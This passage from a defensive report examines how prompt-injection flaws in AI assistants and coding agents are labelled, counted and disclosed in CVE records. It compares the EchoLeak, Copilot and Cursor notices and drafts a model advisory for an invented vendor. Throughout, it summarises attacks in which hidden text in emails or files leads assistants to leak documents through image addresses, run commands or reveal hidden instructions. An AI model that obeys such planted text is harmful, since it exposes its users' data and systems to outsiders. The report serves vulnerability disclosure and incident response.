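- CVE-2024-8309 in LangChain, where prompt injection led to SQL injection.
- CVE-2024-12366 in PandasAI, where it led to remote code execution.
- CVE-2024-48919 in Cursor.

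Before November 2024, a CNA had to classify such flaws by their effects or use a broad injection label. Similarly, the July 2024 release of the CWE catalogue added AI examples to the entries for SQL injection, path traversal and code injection, according to Cisco, which has a seat on the leadership committee of the CWE AI Working Group.

Nobody seems to have relabeled the older records. GCVE's list for CWE-1427 begins with GitLab's CVE-2024-3303 and its next entry is from 2025, so it omits the LangChain and Vanna flaws that MITRE uses as examples of the weakness.

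### How many are there?

GCVE listed 29 records under CWE-1427 in mid-November 2026. An older listing, *CWE 1427*, has seven. The increase reflects both new flaws and wider use of the label, so it can't show how fast the number of injection flaws is growing.

Even the current number depends on the database. Vuln.today, another public database, listed 17 in the same month. One of them is unrelated to language models. It is a flaw in Johnson Controls building-control software that lets an attacker's file load in place of the real one. That kind of error is labeled CWE-427, so someone probably typed an extra digit when labeling it.

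Counts that don't rely on the label vary even more. Jordan, who writes for a security software company, found only the four AI vulnerabilities above for 2024 and 13 for the first part of 2025, three of which involved prompt injection. Wallarm, which sells API security, counted more than 400 for 2024, but Jordan objects that it included almost anything related to an AI product. His own count is too low, since neither year includes GitLab's CVE-2024-3303.

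The largest study, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), presented at the AISec workshop, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. One agent proposed a category for each record and another criticised the proposal. The system then matched the attacks on AI to a NIST taxonomy.

| Category | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in software that AI products depend on ("AI supply chain") | 1.05% | 1,340 |
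| Attacks on the AI itself ("adversarial AI") | 0.52% | 670 |
| No connection to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |

About two thirds of the AI-related records therefore describe ordinary bugs. The adversarial category includes more than prompt injection, so its 670 records can't be compared directly with the few under CWE-1427. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that CWE-1427 covers only a small part of the relevant records.

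The abstract gives no error rate for the sorting, and even a low rate could distort the smallest category. If the agents wrongly put 0.5% of the 126,000 unrelated records into the adversarial category, they would add about 630 false entries, almost as many as the category's total.

Maugeri found that records of attacks on AI became more common from 2024, but several types in NIST's taxonomy were poorly represented. He concluded that current disclosure practices capture these attacks incompletely. He recommended more detailed records, and that future studies read the full advisories as well as the CVE text. Reading the advisories would help with flaws like the one in Copilot, whose CVE description doesn't mention planted text.

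Better language models may not solve the labelling problem soon. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University reported that language models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the right CWE. They often picked a CWE from the right family but not the correct one. Okeke also warned that the labels used to judge the models may contain mistakes because they came from the NVD.

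### When the vendor's label is the only one

On 15 April 2026, NIST began limiting its own labels, scores and product data to priority records. That day, NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Submissions in the first quarter were nearly a third higher than a year earlier.

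NIST also moved its backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" group, and it says it will review records on request only as resources allow. It may still review a flaw in widely used government software, but it probably won't review one in a small open-source coding agent unless attackers exploit it. The record for such a flaw may therefore keep whatever label and score the CNA chose.

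A second change matters for hosted assistants. NIST used to reanalyse any record modified after enrichment, but now does so only if it knows the change materially affects its own data. If the CVE Program added its link to Aim's account of EchoLeak today, NIST might not reconsider a label based on Microsoft's one-sentence description.

Mistakes in product data may also last longer. CVE-2025-64318 is an injection flaw in Salesforce's Anypoint Code Builder. In the record's description and version list, Salesforce identifies releases before 1.12.1 as affected, but the machine-readable product data in the same record stops at 1.11.6. A scanner using only that data would treat version 1.12.0 as safe.

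Third parties sometimes add severity scores that vendors leave out, but these scores can conflict. Salesforce gave no score for CVE-2025-10875, another flaw in the same product, so CISA added one of 6.5. The older listing of CWE-1427 shows 9.8 for the same flaw, with a mark suggesting that an AI system estimated it. A reader who saw only the 9.8 would think the flaw was critical.

### A search that combines labels, names and words

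A more complete search has to approach the records from several directions:

1. Use a database that copies whole CVE records, including the CNA's labels and text, so that the search doesn't depend on NVD enrichment.
2. Collect every record under CWE-1427, and read the descriptions to remove mistakes like the Johnson Controls flaw.
3. List the AI products the company uses, with their older names and add-ons, and collect every record for each one, whatever its label.
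4. To find other products, search the related labels together with words such as "LLM", "agent", "assistant" and "MCP". MITRE's April list of 17 AI-related weaknesses is a good start, but it lacks CWE-829 and CWE-349. MITRE's report on the changes in version 5.0, released in October, shows no new relationships for either, so a searcher should add both by hand.
5. Search titles and descriptions for "prompt injection", "LLM prompting", "crafted prompt", "system prompt" and "command injection".
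6. Merge the results by CVE number, then read the linked advisories and researchers' accounts to see who supplied the malicious text.

The last step is necessary because CWE-1427 also covers direct injection. For example, CVE-2026-126767 describes a flaw that let logged-in users of REMS, a monitoring product, get its assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. That record should be counted as prompt injection, but not as indirect prompt injection.

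The need for the other steps is clear from how two simple searches perform on flaws already known to involve injection:

| Record | Found by CWE-1427? | Found by "prompt injection" in the title or description? |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | Yes | Yes |
| Windsurf, CVE-2025-36730 | Yes | Yes |
| Salesforce Anypoint Code Builder, CVE-2025-10875 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix, CVE-2026-123653 | Yes | No |
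| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | No | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | No | No |
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | No | No |

A search for "command injection" finds the last two because the phrase appears in both descriptions, but it also returns many flaws unrelated to AI. A search by product name finds them with far fewer irrelevant results. The combined search will still miss a record for an unlisted product if the record lacks the CWE-1427 label and its description mentions only "information disclosure" or "remote code execution". It will also miss every flaw that never received a CVE identifier, such as ShadowLeak.

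A company can estimate how many injection flaws its search misses by collecting attacks from researchers' own publications and checking how many the search found. For each attack it missed, the company should look for a CVE number in the researcher's account. If the account gives one, the search terms need improving; otherwise, the flaw may have no record to find.

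## What an advisory tells customers, and how to write and read one

Once customers have found the right record, they have to work out from it whether the flaw affected them and what to do. This can be difficult with an injection flaw, because a vendor can follow every rule for CVE records without explaining how the attack worked, how long it was possible or what traces it would have left.

### What the rules ask for

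The CVE Program recommends that a record include enough detail to tell the flaw apart from similar ones, besides the product, the type or cause, and a public link (rule 5.1.1). The description must summarise the vulnerability and agree with the rest of the record. It can't contain advertising or credit anyone, though a CNA may put credits in a separate field.

No rule calls for a description of the conditions an attack needs, the signs it leaves or the risk that remains after the fix. The rules mention dates only as one way to identify an affected product.

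Vendors have more freedom in their advisories. A CNA should publish an advisory or similar information for each flaw it records, and a vendor that is a CNA must have a public place for these that needs no login. The advisory must include the CVE number and must not contradict the record. The vendor may keep extra details behind a login, but at least one public page must contain the minimum information that supports the record and be online no later than the record.

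A CNA should also correct a record that is materially wrong, although it may consider the effort an update takes and the record's age. In urgent cases, a Top-Level Root can ask the programme's secretariat to make a critical correction that the CNA has not made.

For an injection flaw, the prose description is usually where a customer would learn who could plant the text and what the user had to do, so it still matters. The rules describe the prose in CVE records as "becoming less important" because software now reads most of the record. That is reasonable for a flaw in a PDF reader, where an administrator can learn almost everything from the version range.

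### Three notices compared

The three best-known notices differ a lot in how much they explain. The table covers the CVE records and what Microsoft told customers about EchoLeak.

| Field | EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Command injection | Command injection | No approval needed to create a sensitive settings file, combined with indirect prompt injection |
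| Affected product | Microsoft 365 Copilot, with the hosted-service tag | Copilot and Visual Studio in the title, only Visual Studio 2022 in the product list | Cursor |
| Affected versions | A dash | 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12 | Below 1.3.9 |
| Preconditions | None described | None described, though the severity ratings include user interaction | The project has no such settings file yet |
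| Exposure window | No start date | No dates | No dates |
| Signs of attack | None described | None described | None described |
| Fix | Server-side, no customer action | Version 17.14.12, by implication | Version 1.3.9 |
| Remaining risk | None described | None described | None described |

The Cursor record is the most useful of the three. An administrator can use MITRE's copy to reconstruct the whole attack, from the planted text to the attacker's command. But the record has no workaround for people who can't update, and it leaves out the finders' warning, published by Cato Networks (2025), that clicking "reject" doesn't stop the command.

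Microsoft's one-sentence description of the Copilot flaw attributes it to command injection and adds only that an outsider could use it "to execute code locally". "Locally" fits Microsoft's score for the flaw, but a reader could easily think the attacker must be at the victim's keyboard. In MITRE's copy, the words "prompt injection" appear only in the URL of Rehberger's post, a link the CVE Program added within eight hours of publication. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's data, also includes Microsoft's severity rating ("Important") and its judgement that exploitation was less likely. These details help an administrator decide how soon to patch, but they don't explain how to recognise an attack.

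Vendors can explain this kind of flaw briefly. OSV, a public vulnerability database, has a copy of a fuller advisory for GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. That flaw involved a malicious Git repository buried inside an ordinary project. The advisory lists what triggers the attack, such as the agent entering the wrong folder or running a routine Git command. A code reviewer could act the same day on its list of three ways an attacker could get the repository there: a pull request, a compromised dependency or a project that already contains it.

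### Which editor, and which version?

The Copilot record's product list is precise but probably incomplete. The finders used Visual Studio Code in their demonstrations, but a scanner relying on that list would report nothing on a laptop that had only that editor.

Other databases have copied the omission. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and Intruder, a company that sells vulnerability scanning, both list only Visual Studio 2022 in their entries, each titled *CVE-2025-53773* (2025). Both entries repeat Microsoft's description and product range, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Microsoft revised its part of the record in February 2026 but did not change the product list.

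Microsoft may well have fixed Visual Studio Code in August 2025 too. Embrace The Red reported that the August release fixed the flaw but gave no version number for that editor, so its users had no version to check against and could only install the latest.

A Microsoft record from November 2025 did name the editor. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) copies the entry for CVE-2025-64660, which describes improper access control that lets an "authorized attacker" run code "over a network". In a message that Intruder collected, a researcher posting as Ari_MaccariTA said this was the fix for his bypass of the August patch. If he was right, attackers could still get past Copilot's protections for about three months after that patch. Readers couldn't infer the connection from the two descriptions, which differ on the type of error, the attacker's access and the route of attack.

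The sources disagree about which version of Cursor fixed the flaw. Abu and CyberScoop give 1.3, while the CVE record gives 1.3.9. *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)*, from the South Korean security company AhnLab, lists 1.2.1 and earlier as affected and 1.3.9 as the patched version, citing Cursor's own notice.

If a company had a release between 1.3 and 1.3.9, Abu would consider it safe, the record would mark it as vulnerable, and AhnLab's list of affected versions would leave it out. None of these sources explains the difference. The first repair may have been incomplete, or Cursor may have named the release that was current when it wrote the notice. The company should treat 1.3.9 as the minimum safe version, because all the sources list it as containing the fix.

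Cursor 1.3.9 was safe from this flaw but not from the later attack that changed the capitalisation of the same settings file's name. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* lists versions up to 1.6.23 as vulnerable to that attack.

### How the Copilot flaw acquired a score of 9.6

Microsoft scored CVE-2025-53773 at 7.8, and its record contains no other severity score. Many later pages give it 9.6, including a guide to prompt injection from Cohesity, a data security company. PremAI's *Prompt Injection Attacks in 2025* also gives 9.6 and says the attack came through the description of a pull request. insidejob's *GitHub Copilot prompt injection via PR descriptions enables RCE* is entirely about that version of the attack and calls 9.6 the highest score of any AI-related CVE, although the NVD had scored Cursor's flaw at 9.8.

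Intruder's page shows both true and false details. The top of the page gives the recorded score of 7.8 and an automated summary that correctly names source files, web pages and GitHub issues as routes for the attack. The social media posts below date from February to June 2026, and most repeat the false score of 9.6, the false pull-request route or both. One account posted 9.6 on 8 April, 7.8 on 19 April and 9.6 again in June, each time with the pull-request route.

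Both details match CamoLeak, a flaw in Copilot Chat on GitHub's website. Legit Security scored it at 9.6 and hid the attack's instructions in a pull-request description. But CamoLeak leaked private data and didn't run commands on anyone's computer.

An academic review shows how the two flaws could have become mixed up. The abstract of *Prompt Injection Attacks in Large Language Models and AI Agent Systems* (Gulyamov, Gulyamov and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of 3 November 2025, gives CVE-2025-53773 a score of 9.6. Its introduction lists that CVE and "the CamoLeak CVSS 9.6 exploit" side by side as separate incidents. The abstract of the journal version (Gulyamov, Gulyamov and colleagues, 2026) still has the wrong score, although a later section describes the two flaws under separate headings and gives 9.6 only to CamoLeak.

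Confusion with CamoLeak is a more likely explanation for the 9.6 score than an independent rescoring, though the score alone wouldn't prove a mix-up. Rating the Copilot flaw as a network attack with changed scope, and keeping Microsoft's other ratings, would also give exactly 9.6. But neither insidejob nor the posts include ratings to support the number, and an independent rescoring wouldn't explain the pull requests.

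Two omissions contributed to the confusion. Legit Security gave no CVE number for CamoLeak, so writers who wanted one had to find it elsewhere. VPNCentral used the number of an unrelated malicious package, and BeyondMachines used "CVE-2025-CamoLeak", which isn't a valid identifier. Microsoft's description of the Copilot flaw was so short that readers couldn't tell from it when a writer had matched the flaw to the wrong attack.

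The error could lead a company to take the wrong precautions. According to insidejob, GitHub repaired the flaw through Copilot updates, and readers should audit their pull-request descriptions. A team that followed this advice might leave an outdated copy of Visual Studio 2022 installed and never check the source files and web pages its agents read. Anyone who sees a surprising score or attack route can compare the score with the CVE record and the route with the finder's own account.

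### A model advisory

The following example is for an invented vendor, Fenwick, whose hosted assistant answers questions about a company's email and documents. Its identifier starts with "CVE-1900-", the prefix the CVE Program recommends for examples so that nobody mistakes them for real records.

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | CVE-1900-0107: Hidden text in email could expose documents through Fenwick Assistant |
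| Summary | An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection). If the assistant followed them, it put text from the employee's documents into an image address, and the employee's browser sent that text to the attacker when it loaded the image. |
| Affected | Fenwick Assistant, web version, with the email connection switched on. |
| Exposure window | From 3 March 2026, when Fenwick added images to answers, to 21 May 2026, when the fix reached the last customer. |
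| What an attack needed | An email from any outside sender, and an employee asking a question that led the assistant to read it. The employee did not have to click anything. |
| Success rate | Fenwick tried the most effective known version 200 times, each in a new chat with default settings. It worked 34 times (17%, 95% confidence interval 12% to 23%). Other wordings might work more often. |
| Severity | CVSS 3.1 score 5.3. Fenwick rated attack complexity as high because most attempts fail. Rating it as low would give 6.5. |
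| Signs of attack | The customer's activity log shows which emails the assistant read for each answer. Browser or proxy logs may show image requests with long, unusual addresses. |
| Known exploitation | Fenwick searched all stored answers from 22 March to 21 May and found no attacks. It had already deleted earlier answers, so it cannot rule out attacks between 3 and 21 March. |
| Fix | The assistant no longer loads images from outside domains. This closes the image route completely. |
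| Remaining risk | Fenwick also retrained its filter for hidden instructions. In 200 new tests the assistant still followed them 3 times (1.5%, interval 0.5% to 4%). It could not send data out through images, but it could give the employee a false answer. |
| Customer action | Nothing to install. Customers who used the email connection between 3 and 21 March should check the activity log and consider replacing any passwords or keys the assistant could read. |

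An advisory that gives an attack's success rate also has to give the number of attempts. A rate of 17% could come from one success in six attempts, which is consistent with a wide range of true rates, or from 34 in 200, which narrows the range considerably. The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in those attempts, not for a more skilled attacker or a later model, so the advisory also has to describe the test conditions and warn that other wordings might succeed more often.

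A vendor that sees no successes in 200 tests of an attack should avoid writing "0%". If the true success rate were 1.5%, the chance of 200 independent failures would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. The vendor can instead write that the attack failed in all 200 tests and that the success rate for that version is probably below 1.5%.

In describing the partial mitigation, Fenwick distinguishes the change in code from the change in the model's behaviour. Blocking outside images always works, whatever the model does, while retraining the filter only makes the assistant follow hidden text less often. If the vendor had written "fixed" for both, a customer would reasonably have concluded that hidden text no longer affected the assistant.

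None of this gives an attacker the wording of the email or the filter's weak points. The CVE record could be much shorter than the advisory, and one sentence would be clear enough: "Before 21 May 2026, Fenwick Assistant loaded images from outside domains, which let hidden instructions in an email (indirect prompt injection) expose the recipient's documents when the recipient asked a related question."

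### Getting the notice to the right person

A large company can't review every advisory manually, so vendors also publish them in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a format that software can process. Cybersecurity Dive reported in late 2024 that Microsoft was adopting CSAF alongside its Security Update Guide and an older machine-readable feed. CISA had been recommending the format for more than two years, mainly because it lets customers handle more advisories in less time.

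CSAF speeds up the delivery of advisories but can't supply facts the vendor left out. The Copilot CVE record is already machine-readable, and any program can extract its exact version range, but that range doesn't include Visual Studio Code. Hosted assistants have no installed version to match, so a company could list the ones it uses and have its software forward any notice about them to whoever manages that service.

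Cloud providers also announce flaws through their own channels. Microsoft sends notices about Azure flaws through Service Health, a part of the Azure portal, under "Security advisories". Each notice typically has an overview, the action required and links to support, and a separate tab may list the customer's affected resources. Anyone with permission to read the subscription can usually open the notice, but if the flaw affects the organisation's whole account, only its top-level administrators can. Customers can set up alerts by text message, email or webhook (an automatic message to another program).

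Microsoft's description of this system dates from its older CVE policy. The system notifies only customers who have vulnerable resources or need to act, so it might never notify a customer about a flaw that Microsoft has already fixed. It is also for Azure, so a company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot shouldn't rely on it to learn about another flaw like EchoLeak. The company should also watch the Security Update Guide, where Microsoft publishes CVEs for both Azure and Copilot.

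### After a "no action required" notice

Suppose a company with 400 employees receives Fenwick's advisory. The company has nothing to install, but it needs to find out whether anyone attacked it before the fix.

1. Establish who used the assistant during the exposure window, and save the relevant logs before they expire. In this company, 60 employees had used it with email connected. If a notice has no start date, the company should count from the day it first switched the assistant on. For EchoLeak, that would mean every day of Copilot use until Microsoft's repair in May 2025.
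2. Check the logs and mailboxes. The company searches for answers based on outside email, then inspects those emails for hidden text. It finds that on 12 March two employees asked questions that led the assistant to read a malicious message. Its proxy logs go back only to April, so it can't tell whether any data left. A clean proxy log wouldn't always settle the matter either, since EchoLeak sent data through an ordinary Microsoft Teams address.
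3. Review what the assistant could reach for those two people on that date, including shared folders and connected services. Permissions may have changed since. One of the two could open a spreadsheet containing the keys to a payment system.
4. Replace secrets if the evidence warrants it. At Fenwick's measured rate, two independent attempts have about a 31% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.83²), so the company should replace the payment keys. It has no good reason to reset all 400 employees' passwords. With no sign of an attack but poor logs, it might replace only the most valuable secrets within the assistant's reach.
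5. Look for anything the attacker could have left behind, such as instructions in the assistant's memory, new connections or changed settings. A server-side fix may not remove these.
6. Ask the vendor about whatever the notice leaves open.

A general question such as "Were we affected?" invites a general reassurance. These are harder to answer vaguely:

- On what date did the flaw first exist, and when did the fix reach our account?
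- Which logs did you search for attacks, over what period, and what were you looking for?
- Can you run the same search on our account, or give us the data to do it?
- Which of our data could the assistant read, and could it also change anything or send messages?
- Did you remove a permission or close a channel, or did you only make the model less likely to obey?
- How often does the original attack still work, and in how many tests?

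The company should send these questions on the first day, while it is still collecting its own logs, because the vendor may also be deleting old data on a schedule. If the vendor can't give a start date or won't describe its search, the company has to rely on steps 1 to 5 and assume the longest plausible window. Meanwhile, it can disconnect outside email from the assistant, which would stop this route even if the repair is incomplete.
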